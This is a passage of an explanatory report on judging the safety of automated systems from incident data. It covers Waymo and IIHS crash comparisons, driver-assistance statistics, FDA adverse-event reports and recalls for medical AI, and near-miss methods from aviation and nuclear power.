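The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by car insurers, made its own comparison for 2021 to 2024. Its summary, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), reports that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes and 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. The full paper is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026).

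Waymo accounted for unreported crashes by raising the human rate, whereas the institute removed Waymo crashes that a human driver probably wouldn't have reported. The researchers first discarded duplicate records, then events in which the automation was off, the car was not on a public road or no real crash took place. That left 736 crashes from all companies. They then read the narratives and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. For example, an airbag deployment counted as reportable, but a crash after which someone complained of pain and left the scene did not.

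Only 22% of the 736 crashes met this test. Waymo accounted for 89 of them, including 64 in which the car had no human driver. Waymo's driverless cars covered about 50 million miles in the period, so they had 1.28 reportable crashes per million miles. A 68% reduction therefore implies a human rate of about 4 per million miles. Given the chance variation in a count of 64, the reduction could be anywhere between about 59% and 75%.

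The institute found a reduction of 35% in San Francisco, compared with 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than the human rate, but that figure is based on little data. The San Francisco figure is much lower than Waymo's 90%, but the two comparisons measure different things.

| | Waymo | IIHS |
|---|---|---|
| Producer | The developer | An independent institute, using Waymo's mileage |
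| Period | Up to June 2026 | 2021 to 2024 |
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million | About 50 million |
| Crashes compared | Those with a reported injury | Those a reasonable person would report to police |
| Unreported human crashes | Raises the human rate | Removes minor Waymo crashes |
| Reduction in San Francisco | 90% | 35% |

The institute's main figure includes crashes that only damaged property, and many drivers don't report those even when they should. Suppose human drivers in a city have 100 reportable crashes over some distance but tell the police about 40, while Waymo has 26 over the same distance and reports all of them. Waymo's true reduction would be 74%, but comparing only reported crashes would give 35%. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* also suggests that inconsistent police reporting may explain the San Francisco result.

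Underreporting would explain why San Francisco differs from Phoenix and Los Angeles only if San Francisco drivers reported an unusually small share of their minor crashes. Waymo's cars may also be less effective at preventing minor crashes in dense traffic. Even a car that drives perfectly can be hit from behind, and Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did but were rear-ended only 40% less often.

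Waymo's adjustment for location probably widens the gap between the two San Francisco figures, because it gives more weight to the riskiest parts of the city. The institute instead compared Waymo with human drivers across the same broad areas. Calculating an injury rate for San Francisco alone with the institute's method would show how much of the gap comes from minor crashes.

### Objections to Waymo's comparison

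Waymo has an interest in the result, and its researchers made many choices that could have favoured the company. Peer review offers some protection against bias, and so does the published list of crashes, which anyone can match with the federal reports. The institute's study offers better protection, because its researchers chose a different method and found a similar reduction in injury crashes, 81% compared with Waymo's 82%. But both studies rely on Waymo's crash reports and mileage. For there to be no reduction at all, the true mileage would have to be less than a fifth of what Waymo claims, or the company would have to be hiding more than 800 injury crashes. Neither is plausible for a company under this much scrutiny, though smaller errors are possible.

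The average driver may not be the right benchmark, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, and many of them drive older cars. Waymo says its study measures what happens when its cars join the traffic that exists today. That comparison is reasonable for a city, but a passenger choosing between a robotaxi and a sober professional driver needs a different one. Nobody records how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so their crash rate is unknown. It would have to be less than 18% of the average for Waymo's advantage in injury crashes to disappear.

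Better evidence on newer cars comes from the reinsurer Swiss Re, which worked with Waymo to compare insurance claims over 25 million driverless miles with those for human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Waymo had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer bodily injury claims. Its advantage over human-driven cars of all ages was only slightly larger, so the age of human drivers' cars explains little of it.

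The 32% correction for unreported injuries is a national estimate, and reporting habits differ between cities. Without the correction, Waymo's overall reduction falls from 82% to 74%. The reduction in Los Angeles is the most sensitive, falling from 65% to 49%. The correction therefore affects the size of the reduction, but not whether there is one. Airbag crashes are a useful check because Waymo applies no correction to them and it is clear whether an airbag has deployed. Waymo had 0.29 airbag crashes per million miles against a benchmark of 1.61, also an 82% reduction.

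Counting airbag deployments also helps because a Waymo's airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside. Robotaxis never carry a driver and travel empty between passengers, so their crashes could injure fewer people even if their driving were no safer.

Leaving freeways out of the benchmark raises the human crash rate, because freeways generally have fewer crashes per mile than city streets. This is the right choice if the cars being compared drive on city streets. Any freeway miles left in Waymo's total would overstate its advantage, but not by much. Even if they made up a tenth of the total and human drivers would have had no injury crashes on them, the reduction in injury crashes would still be 80%.

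The exclusion's more important effect is that the results are not evidence about freeway driving, where Waymo has had trouble. Stillman's *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior* reported in July 2026 that the company had recalled thousands of vehicles and suspended freeway service after its cars drove through construction zones at speed. Someone who applied the 82% to freeways would have missed this hazard.

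Waymo also leaves out crashes in which its car touched nothing, because police data don't count human drivers whose cars touched nothing either. That keeps the comparison fair, but it would hide a problem if driverless cars were more likely than people to stop suddenly and cause other vehicles to collide. The federal order requires reports of such crashes, so researchers could study them separately. Other problems may not cause a crash. Streetsblog points out that the institute's study doesn't count Waymos that block emergency vehicles, park in bike lanes or pass school buses.

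### Deaths

At the national death rate RAND used, about three people would die over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. That mileage is just short of the 275 million death-free miles RAND's calculation requires. A single death would have made the evidence much weaker, because a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have about a 20% chance of one death or none over that distance.

Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths because it considers its mileage too small for a statistically significant result. Its reported 95% reduction in serious-injury crashes doesn't show whether its fleet has a lower rate of fatal crashes. That category contains three crashes, and the reduction would be the same whether all three were fatal or none were. Three fatal crashes would be roughly in line with the national rate, while none would suggest a safer fleet.

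More driving could settle the question fairly soon if the cars are much safer than human drivers. If Waymo's true death rate is 80% below the national one, a test of 578 million miles that allows up to two deaths would have about an 87% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that the cars have a lower death rate than human drivers. At its average pace since January 2025, Waymo would reach that distance in about two more years. If its true rate were only 20% lower, the test would require billions of miles. Either test would also need a better benchmark than the national rate, which includes freeways and country roads and counts deaths instead of vehicles in fatal crashes.

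Waymo has tried to get an answer sooner by simulating fatal crashes that happened in Chandler, Arizona, with its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This suggests that the cars would prevent many of the deaths that people cause. The simulation can't reveal kinds of fatal crash that only a driverless car would cause, because the researchers started from crashes that people had.

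### Operators that publish less

The institute could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because no other company had volunteered its driverless mileage. It found 50 reportable crashes for Cruise, ten for Zoox and ten for the remaining companies combined. Human drivers have about four such crashes per million miles, or 50 in about 12.5 million miles. Whether Cruise's record was good or bad depends on whether its cars had driven much more or much less than that.

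California's annual filings include some mileage data and the number of times test drivers took over from the software, but they cover only one state. To compare companies across the country, researchers would need each company's mileage by month and city, with driverless miles listed separately from those with a human at the wheel. Companies already have these figures, so reporting them would take little extra work.

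Even with mileage data, someone would have to judge which crashes to compare. Teoh and colleagues say their method, reading the crash narratives, is unsustainable as fleets grow. NHTSA expects about 5,400 reportable crashes a year involving automated driving systems, more than seven times the 736 the institute assessed in its entire study. Companies can also ask to keep the narratives confidential. Adding a few standard fields to the reports, such as repair cost and whether the police attended, would make much of this reading unnecessary.

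### Cars with a supervising driver

Crash records are much harder to interpret when a human is supposed to supervise the car, as with the driver assistance Tesla sells to the public. The crash rate then measures the software and the driver together.

Suppose the software makes a dangerous mistake once every 10,000 miles, and the driver prevents a crash 99 times out of 100. The car would crash once every million miles, about a quarter as often as human drivers in the institute's study. If the company removed the driver and nothing else changed, the same software would crash 100 times per million miles, or 25 times as often as people. The crash record would contain almost no sign of this, because the driver had prevented nearly all the crashes. Supervision can also get worse over time. IIHS warns that monitoring is monotonous and tires drivers, and that many drivers trust the technology too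 much.

Where people use driver assistance can also distort the comparison. Suppose drivers have one crash per million miles on freeways and three on other roads, and do a third of their driving on freeways. Their average is about 2.3 crashes per million miles. If 90% of the miles driven with a driver-assistance system are on freeways, and the system has no effect on safety, its crash rate would be 1.2, so it would appear to roughly halve the risk of a crash.

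The federal record is also less complete for driver assistance. Most cars with these systems are privately owned, and NHTSA notes that a manufacturer may never learn of a crash unless the owner gets in touch. Manufacturers whose cars send back data automatically learn of more crashes, so their cars can appear more dangerous than others. Tesla's cars are connected in this way, so comparing its crash count with that of a manufacturer with older technology would be unfair to Tesla. But a comparison with Waymo would favour Tesla, because Waymo also has to report tow-aways and minor damage.

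A fair comparison between Tesla's driver assistance and ordinary driving would need the miles driven with the system engaged on each type of road, a crash count that doesn't depend on owners' reports, and a benchmark of drivers in cars of similar age. Even that would show only how safe the system is with a driver watching it. According to Stillman, Tesla has said it aims to deploy its Cybercab robotaxi without a steering wheel or pedals. To support a safety claim about that car, Tesla would need data from driverless miles, or a record of what the software would have done each time a supervising driver stepped in.

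## What do adverse event reports show about medical AI?

Most medical AI also works under human supervision. A radiologist reads the same scan that the software analyzes, and a nurse decides how to respond to a warning. When they correct a mistake, it leaves as little trace as a crash that a driver prevents, and the mistakes they miss are harder to notice than crashes. The main public record of such mistakes in the United States is MAUDE, the FDA's database of adverse event reports about medical devices. It has revealed some hazards but contains very little information about how often AI tools are wrong.

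### How a report reaches the FDA

Manufacturers, importers and "user facilities" such as hospitals must file reports. A manufacturer must report any death or serious injury that its device may have contributed to, and any malfunction likely to cause one if it happened again. It normally has 30 days to report, or five if it must act urgently to protect the public. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries but not malfunctions. Doctors and patients can report voluntarily.

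The adverse event report form records the device, its manufacturer, the dates of the event and the report, and whether the event was a malfunction, an injury, a death or something else, according to *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery*. It also has space for a description of the event and the manufacturer's account of its investigation. Readers usually have to look in those two passages to find out what the software got wrong.

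In March 2026, the FDA launched a single platform for all its adverse event reports, the Adverse Event Monitoring System, which was due to replace MAUDE that May. The agency plans to publish reports in real time. The new system will make reports easier to search, but unreported events will still be missing.

### How a missed diagnosis disappears

One missed diagnosis that did reach MAUDE concerns HeartFlow, whose software uses a CT scan to estimate whether narrowed arteries are restricting blood flow to the heart. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a patient who received a negative result in January 2019. The patient later had serious chest pain, another scan showed that the result had been wrong, and doctors urgently referred the patient for a heart procedure. HeartFlow reported an injury, then concluded that an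 analyst, not the software, had made the mistake.

Babic and colleagues consider "injury" the wrong label because the device did not cause the harm. Whether it did depends on what counts as the device. If an analyst's work is part of how a company produces each result, the patient was relying on both the analyst and the software.

That error came to light because the symptoms returned and someone checked the earlier result. If a tool for detecting lung clots misses a small clot but the radiologist sees it, the patient gets treatment and there is no injury to report. In Mansuri and colleagues' study, radiologists had found all of the roughly 430 clots that the tool missed, since their reports served as the ground truth. The manufacturer might have to report such a miss as a malfunction, but only if it hears about it, and a radiologist who has just found the clot has little reason to tell it.

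If the radiologist misses the clot too, the patient may recover without treatment, and nobody learns of the error. If the patient comes back a week later with a larger clot, the doctors may assume it is new. Someone has to reopen the first scan to discover that the clot was already there.

The hospital may then blame only the radiologist, because the labels of such tools typically make the clinician responsible for the diagnosis. *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases* (Kale, Dattani and colleagues, 2024) lists three reasons that device events go unreported: failure to connect the event with a device, not knowing how to report it, and a general culture of not reporting.

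Even a doctor who suspects the software has to show that the delay may have contributed to a serious injury, which is difficult if the patient was already ill. Without an injury, the question is whether the tool malfunctioned. A tool with a sensitivity of 95% will miss one clot in twenty when it works as its maker promised, so the maker can reasonably call any single miss normal performance.

Babic and colleagues make the same point about tools that give probabilities. If a tool gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease and the patient is healthy, the estimate may still be right. If only 30 of 100 patients given an 80% chance have the disease, the tool is badly wrong, but no report about one patient would reveal that.

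### What the reports contain

An analysis of 266 MAUDE reports from 2015 to October 2021 covered 25 devices that use machine learning. Sebin and Karaman Sebin (2026), in *From model failure to system harm*, cite its finding that 16% of the reports described harm and 4% described near misses. An event counted as a near miss only if someone stepped in to prevent harm. Another 66% of the reports described hazards, such as inaccurate measurements, that could have caused harm in other circumstances.

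Most of these reports had little to do with AI. The analysts traced only 25 of the 266 mainly to an algorithm's errors. One mammography machine accounted for 184 reports, mostly because of hardware failures, such as parts that moved unexpectedly or scans that stopped midway. Of the 43 reports of harm, 23 concerned extra exposure to X-rays, usually because staff had to repeat a scan.

The analysts attributed 18 reports to the way people used a device and 248 to faults in the device itself. Ten of the 18 described harm, compared with 33 of the 248, so harm was about four times as common in reports of misuse. People who misuse a device and come to no harm seldom report it, so these figures don't show that misuse is four times as dangerous.

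The reports about misuse revealed a hazard that accuracy tests would have missed. Five people had heart attacks while a home heart monitor showed that their heart rhythm was normal. The monitor was not designed to detect heart attacks, and a normal rhythm doesn't rule one out. At least one of the five delayed seeking help because of the result. The manufacturer blamed the users, but it could have changed the wording of normal results.

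Babic and colleagues assembled a larger set, with 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 and 823 AI devices. A "device" here is a product with FDA clearance, not a single machine. Two products accounted for 594 of the reports (63%). One identifies microbes in laboratory samples, and the other is a blood glucose monitor that works with a phone app. The paper also claims that fewer than five devices account for over 98% of the reports, but the four most reported product types in its table make up only 82%.

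Babic and colleagues warn against concluding that the two products are bad, since their makers may simply be diligent about reporting. Errors in these products may also be easier to notice, because a patient who doubts a glucose reading can prick a finger again but has no similar way to check a scan.

The reports also lack detail. None of the 943 included the event's location, 32% had no date (compared with 22% for medical devices in general), and 30% left out the reporter's occupation (compared with 13%). The event categories can also mislead. Only two reports recorded a death, both in users of the glucose monitor, and both reporters indicated that the monitor was not to blame.

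The form has no category for drift, a change over time in a system's inputs or in the relation between those inputs and the correct answers. It also has none for a tool that works worse for one group of patients than another. A hospital that discovered either problem could describe it in the narrative, but an analyst would have trouble finding it there. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* reports that device codes don't identify AI products and that automated text analysis was too inaccurate to replace manual screening.

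### What recalls add

A recall is a manufacturer's correction or removal of a product that has a problem. Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, found that manufacturers had recalled 43 of the 903 AI devices on the FDA's list at the end of August 2024, or 4.8%. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, give the same figure, which they took from the earlier study.

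*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) reported a higher count, with 60 of 950 devices (6.3%) recalled as of November 2024. Those devices had 182 recalls in total. Three months of new recalls are unlikely to explain the gap, so the two teams probably matched devices to recalls differently.

Ren and colleagues' raw figures suggest that devices with less clinical evidence were more likely to be recalled.

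| Clinical study reported at clearance | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| No | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Not stated | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

The difference in recall rates shrank after adjustment for other features of the devices. Devices with no information about a study had 1.39 times the recall rate of devices with it (95% interval 0.84 to 3.52), so the data are compatible with no difference. The paper still reports an association because its criterion was at least an 80% probability that the effect pointed in one direction.

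Lee and colleagues found a stronger link, with the odds of a recall 2.8 times as high for devices without clinical validation (95% interval 1.6 to 4.7). But they did not adjust for whether the product included hardware. In the other study, manufacturers had recalled 12.1% of products that combined software with a machine, compared with 2.1% of software-only products. If products with hardware are also less likely to have clinical validation, hardware explains some of the apparent effect of lacking it.

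Ren and colleagues also searched for MAUDE reports and for field safety notices, in which manufacturers tell European users about a correction. They found neither for 826 of the 903 devices, yet manufacturers had recalled 22 of those 826, about half of all the recalled devices. Some of the 22 may have had reports under a different product name, but a hospital that relied on an empty search would have been wrongly reassured about many recalled devices.

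### Why a short record is not a good record

Dividing the 943 reports by the 823 devices gives 1.1 reports per device. That is not a failure rate, because it doesn't account for how much people use each device or what share of its failures they report.

A product with few reports may still have a serious fault. Babic and colleagues found only two reports about a platform that lets hospital staff monitor patients' heart rates remotely. In both, the system had failed to send an emergency alert to the right people.

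Their table also lists two reports under the FDA's product code for software that flags urgent scans. The lung-clot tool alone missed hundreds of clots at one health system, so two reports can't realistically reflect how often such tools fail. Most of the AI devices that the FDA has cleared are for radiology (1,059 of 1,357), according to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*.

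A lack of recalls is no better evidence of good performance. A manufacturer issues a recall after it finds a problem with the product, so a tool that loses accuracy because one hospital bought a new scanner may never be recalled. Companies may also correct faults through software updates that they don't label as recalls, and Lee and colleagues had to leave those updates out.

More recalls may even be a sign of better monitoring. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices that Lee and colleagues studied but accounted for 92% of the recalls. The researchers suggest that investors may push such companies to launch too early. The companies may also have more customers and more staff looking for faults.

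### Methods that measure performance

Measuring a diagnostic tool's sensitivity requires finding the cases it missed. Checking only the scans it flagged shows how many alerts were false, but not how many cases it missed. Four methods can provide some of that information.

| Method | What it can measure | What it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| External validation | Sensitivity and false alarms at a new site | Outputs and correct answers for a full set of past cases | Describes one site and period |
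| Audit of unflagged cases | Misses in current use | Experts to re-read a random sample | Takes many readings if the disease is rare |
| Registry | Differences between sites, and rare failures | The same data from many hospitals | Depends on each hospital's ground truth |
| Linking outputs to later outcomes | Misses that became apparent later | Patients' records after the scan | Loses patients who go elsewhere, and treatment changes outcomes |

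A registry is a shared database to which many hospitals send the same kinds of information about each case. It helps most with failures that are too rare for one hospital to recognise as a pattern. If a tool fails badly once a year at each of 50 hospitals, staff at any one hospital see what looks like an isolated failure, but researchers using the registry can compare 50 cases from that year.

The best-known external validation of a medical AI tool tested a model that warns hospital staff about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model was made by Epic, whose software stores patient records for many American hospitals. Epic had reported an AUC of up to 0.83. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen one who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. In 2021, independent researchers at the University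 of Michigan reported an AUC of 0.63 across 38,455 stays at the university's hospital.

Sepsis developed in 2,552 of those stays. At the alert threshold the researchers examined, the model flagged 6,971 stays, of which 843 involved sepsis. It missed two thirds of the cases, and about seven in eight of its alerts were false. Only 183 of the patients it correctly flagged had not received timely antibiotics. Staff would have had to respond to about 38 alerts to find one such patient.

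The researchers could calculate these figures because they had the records of every stay, including those without an alert. Individual reports could not have produced the figures, because a nurse who checks on a patient after a false alarm has no injury to report, and a doctor who treats sepsis without an alert may not think about the model.

Counting alerts is an easier form of monitoring, but it can only show that something has changed. Sepsis alerts more than doubled across a group of American hospitals in the weeks after the first COVID-19 patients arrived. Many of the new patients were very ill, so the count alone could not show how many of the extra alerts were wrong.

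### When treatment hides the right answer

A correct alert can look like a false alarm if treatment prevents the condition it predicted. Suppose a model flags 1,000 patients, 200 of whom would develop sepsis without treatment. Staff give antibiotics to all 1,000, which prevents half of the cases. The hospital's records then show sepsis in only 100 of these patients, so the alerts appear to have been correct for 10% of them when the true figure was 20%. If the treatment had prevented every case, all 1,000 alerts would look like false alarms.

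Treatment can also make a poor model look good. Researchers often identify sepsis in hospital records partly from doctors' orders for antibiotics and blood tests. If an alert prompts a doctor to place those orders for a patient who has no infection, researchers may count that patient as a case of sepsis and the alert as correct. A model that uses the orders as inputs also looks better than it is, because its risk score rises once a doctor suspects sepsis, when a warning is of little use.

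This makes trends in accuracy hard to interpret. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a model that the US Veterans Health Administration used nationwide. Over time, a smaller share of its positive predictions came true. Drift could explain the decline. But if clinicians were acting on the predictions, they may have become better at preventing the predicted events, which would also lower the model's measured accuracy.

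Hospitals can avoid the problem before launch by running a model silently, so that staff don't see its predictions and can't act on them. Once staff can see the alerts, the most reliable approach is to withhold them for some patients or clinics at random and compare the results. Staff may object to withholding a warning that could save someone. That objection is weaker while nobody knows whether the alerts help, so the best time for a randomised comparison is early in a rollout.

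An evaluation of a recent deployment in Kenya used both a comparison of this kind and a review of individual cases. Sebin and Karaman Sebin report that reviewers examined 1,469 consultations at 16 primary-care clinics where a language model made recommendations to clinicians. The reviewers found actively harmful recommendations in 115 consultations (7.8%), and 67 of these ended up in the final notes. In 118 consultations, they judged that an existing risk had been fully dealt with.

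A later trial with 9,691 patients randomised groups instead of individuals. It found no significant difference in treatment failure at 14 days, and its investigators attributed no serious adverse events to the model. If half the patients were in the model group, the zero-failure bound from earlier would put the rate of such events below about one in 1,600. The real limit is looser, because outcomes for patients at the same clinic are not independent and the investigators had to judge which events the model had caused.

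That trial found no serious adverse events, although the earlier review had found harmful advice in about one consultation in thirteen. Both results can be true because clinicians rejected some of the bad advice and many patients recover whatever their doctor does. The developer can use the review to see what to fix, but the trial is better evidence about whether patients were worse off.

### What regulators ask for

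American rules still centre on individual events. The FDA describes adverse event reports as only one of its sources of information on devices after release. In September 2025, it asked for public comments on how to measure AI devices' performance in real use, including how to detect drift. The request created no new duties for manufacturers.

The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to monitor their devices once they are on the market and to issue field safety notices when they correct a safety problem. The AI Act will add monitoring duties for high-risk systems, but not before December 2027. European records are scattered. Ren and colleagues had to gather notices from regulators' websites in 18 countries, and the EU's shared device database still lacked its planned module for incident reports. Neither American nor European rules generally require manufacturers of diagnostic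 tools to publish the sensitivity their tools achieve after release.

Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers report every three months whether they have significantly updated the training data or the conditions of use have changed. They also want manufacturers to check whether similar patients get similar results and to assess performance for different patient groups. These reports would cover problems that no single patient's case can reveal, but they would require someone to measure those problems.

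The expert time required is a serious objection, especially for rare diseases. Measuring a sensitivity of about 87% to within five percentage points takes roughly 174 patients who have the disease. If 11% of scans show it, as with the lung clots, experts need to read about 1,600 scans, which takes around 130 hours at five minutes each. If only 1% of scans show it, the reading takes more than 1,400 hours. Few hospitals could spare that much time every three months, but a registry could divide the reading among its members. Experts could also read a larger share of the scans most likely to contain a miss, as long as the analysis corrects for the uneven sampling.

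Privacy is a problem because the manufacturer has the software while the hospital has the patients' records. A patient whose clot was missed may also go to a different hospital. Hospitals could do the comparison themselves and send the manufacturer only totals, but in small groups a total of one or two may identify a patient. Checking whether a tool is fair also requires data on race, age and sex, which hospitals may record badly and patients may not want to share.

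It may be impossible to know whether a model's prediction was correct. For example, once a patient has had antibiotics, no expert can establish for certain whether sepsis would have developed without them. Manufacturers can fairly object to a rule that demands an accuracy figure in such cases, but they and the hospitals could still record what the model predicted, which version made the prediction, when staff saw it and what they did next. Unlike a stored scan, which experts can re-read years later, the time a nurse saw an alert can't be reliably reconstructed if nobody recorded it.

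## Can near misses stand in for accidents?

Waymo's three serious crashes in 271 million miles give engineers little to learn from. Near misses are far more common. An operator that has four accidents in a year can't tell whether its long-run average is one a year or ten. If it also records 400 independent near misses, it knows the long-run rate of near misses to within about 10%.

To learn about accidents from that rate, the operator has to know how the two are related. If *N* is the number of near misses per unit of exposure and *p* is the number of accidents per near miss, the accident rate is *N* × *p*. Near-miss methods therefore assume that near misses and accidents share causes, and that analysts know *p*, or at least that it hasn't changed. If a change to the system halves *N* but doubles *p*, the accident rate stays the same.

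### Confidential reports from air crews

In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its way into Washington's Dulles airport after its pilots and air traffic control misunderstood each other. All 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain, according to NASA (2021). The United pilots told their airline, but the company had no channel for warning other airlines.

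In 1975, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, set up a reporting programme and offered to waive penalties for people who used it. Many in the industry were wary of reporting to an agency that could punish them. *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* explains that the FAA therefore asked NASA to collect the reports. The resulting Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976.

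A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule can avoid a fine or suspension by sending NASA a report within ten days, as long as the FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years. This protection does not cover accidents or crimes. Two analysts screen each report within five working days. They may phone the reporter for details, and they combine reports about the same event. They then remove anything that could identify the reporter and destroy the original report. NASA says the reporting system has never revealed a reporter's identity.

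If a report describes a continuing hazard, the analysts send an alert to whoever can fix it. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* lists 2,068,784 reports and 7,436 alerts by the end of 2023, or about one alert for every 280 reports. NASA can't order anyone to act on an alert, but some recipients do. Los Angeles International Airport replied to one by promising to enlarge and move a painted X so that pilots would not mistake a closed area for one in use. NASA chose this example to show the system's success, so it doesn't show how often alerts lead to repairs.

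Like other incident counts, the number of ASRS reports is a poor measure of safety. It fell 39%, from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's air traffic. The reports are much more useful for finding hazards, and the United crew's account is the kind of report that could have warned TWA.

### Routine analysis of airline flight data

Flight data analysis covers every recorded flight, whether or not the crew noticed a problem. Recorders store the aircraft's speed, height, engine settings and control movements. The airline downloads these data and runs software that flags when a flight went outside set limits, such as by approaching the runway too fast. Analysts discard sensor errors and look for patterns. Many airlines let only a trusted intermediary, often a pilot from the union, identify and contact the crew.

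This method produces rates because the airline knows how many flights it checked. Suppose the software finds that 120 of 4,000 approaches to one airport (3%) were too fast, compared with 0.5% elsewhere. The airline changes its procedure there, and only 40 of the next 4,000 approaches are too fast. A drop that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. The airline might have had to wait decades for enough runway accidents to show the same thing.

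There is also a physical reason to expect fewer accidents, since a faster aircraft needs more runway to stop. The analysis still doesn't show how many accidents the change prevented, because that depends on *p*.

The software finds only the kinds of event that someone has defined. If a crew misreads an instruction but lands normally, the flight may look routine. Recorder data also don't show why the pilots acted as they did. The reference article *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* notes that many flight data programmes encourage crews to write a report when the data trigger an alert, which gives the airline both the measurements and the crew's explanation.

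### How close a reactor came to core damage

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) estimates *p* separately for each event it analyses in its Accident Sequence Precursor programme, which it started after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island damaged the reactor's core. A precursor is an event or equipment fault that left a plant with fewer safeguards against core damage. Analysts use a model of the plant to calculate the chance that the remaining safeguards would also have failed.

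Most reports don't need the full calculation. According to the *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025), the programme screened out 141 of the 165 reports that plants filed in 2024. Nine of the other 24 events were precursors, and an inspection revealed a tenth precursor. A fault that didn't shut the reactor down counts as a precursor if it raised the chance of core damage by at least one in a million.

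One of the most serious recent precursors happened at the Duane Arnold nuclear plant in Iowa on 10 August 2020. A storm with winds above 100 mph damaged all six of the plant's outside power sources. Reactor fuel keeps producing heat after shutdown, so the plant still needed power to cool it. Two diesel generators supplied it for about 25 hours, until operators reconnected the plant to the grid, and the core was unharmed.

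A simplified calculation shows how close the plant came to an accident. The chances below are invented, but outside power did take about a day to return.

| Further failure | Chance |
|---|---|
| Both diesel generators fail | 1 in 100 |
| Both steam-driven cooling pumps then fail | 1 in 40 |
| The pumps work, but the portable backup equipment fails | 1 in 25 |
| Outside power doesn't return in time | Certain |

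In this example, the core could be damaged in two ways. The generators and the steam-driven pumps could all fail, which has a probability of

1/100 × 1/40 = 0.00025.

Alternatively, the generators could fail and the pumps work for a while, but the portable equipment meant to take over could fail:

1/100 × 39/40 × 1/25 = 0.00039.

The total is 0.00064, or about one in 1,600. NRC's *Loss of Offsite Power caused by High Winds during Derecho* (2021) used a far more detailed model and reached an average estimate of 0.0008, or one in 1,250. The most likely route to core damage was the first one above, with a probability of 0.00023.

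The hardest part is deciding how far the failures depend on each other. If each generator had a one in 30 chance of failing and the two were independent, both would fail once in 900 times, and the total would be nine times lower. But the storm could have stopped both generators, because it washed debris into the water that cooled them. The debris clogged the strainer for one, and the pressure across the other strainer rose to 11 pounds per square inch, against a limit of 15.

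The NRC's uncertainty range ran from one in 10,000 to one in 500. The estimate also depended heavily on portable equipment, for which reliability data were scarce. Without credit for that equipment, it rose to about one in 130. The estimate is rough but still useful, because even the low end of the range is 100 times the one-in-a-million threshold.

A count of precursors would not have shown how serious the Duane Arnold event was. The programme identified 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, and just two of them, including Duane Arnold, accounted for about 65% of the total risk. On average, those two each carried about 67 times as much risk as each of the others. Hunter found no significant trend in the total number of precursors over the decade, but a single event like Duane Arnold could change the total risk while barely changing the count.

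The calculation can include only accident routes that analysts know about. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) says most of the agency's plant models leave out fires and floods that start inside the plant, so analysts have to assess those separately. A driverless car has no comparable model that lists its safeguards and the chance that each will fail.

### Heinrich's ratio

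A much older approach uses the same *p* for every near miss. Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, claimed in *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931) that for every accident causing a major injury there were 29 causing minor injuries and 300 causing none. Safety managers often draw these numbers as a triangle, and many have concluded that reducing the small events at the bottom will reduce the serious ones at the top in proportion.

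Heinrich's evidence can't be checked because the underlying records are unavailable, according to Fred Manuele, a safety consultant who reviewed the book's editions in 2011. Heinrich also said his ratio applied to 330 accidents of the same kind involving the same person. That is much narrower than a ratio between all the minor and serious accidents in a factory, where cut fingers and explosions have little in common.

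On the road, the ratio of near crashes to crashes varies widely between types of event. In the 100-Car Naturalistic Driving Study, published in 2006, researchers at Virginia Tech fitted about 100 cars with cameras and sensors and recorded 69 crashes and 761 near crashes. Conflicts with a vehicle ahead accounted for 380 near crashes and 15 crashes, or about 25 to 1. Single-vehicle events accounted for 48 near crashes and 24 crashes, or 2 to 1.

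Suppose a new warning system halved both crashes and near crashes with vehicles ahead. Total near crashes would fall by 25%, but total crashes would fall by 11%. A company that assumed a fixed ratio of near crashes to crashes would claim more than twice the true reduction in crashes.

Waymo's figures also don't fit a single ratio. About one in 18 injury crashes in the human benchmark is serious, compared with three of Waymo's 183, or one in 61. At the human ratio, Waymo's 183 would have included about ten serious crashes. Three is a small number, and more crashes may prove serious as police reports arrive, but if ten were expected, chance alone would produce three or fewer less than 1% of the time.

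The human ratio made Waymo look too dangerous, but a fixed ratio can also hide danger. An explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people in 2005. The independent panel that BP commissioned concluded that the company had wrongly taken improving personal injury rates as a sign that its refineries were controlling the risk of such disasters. Those rates reflect accidents such as slips and falls, which are a poor guide to hazards such as the pressure in a tank.

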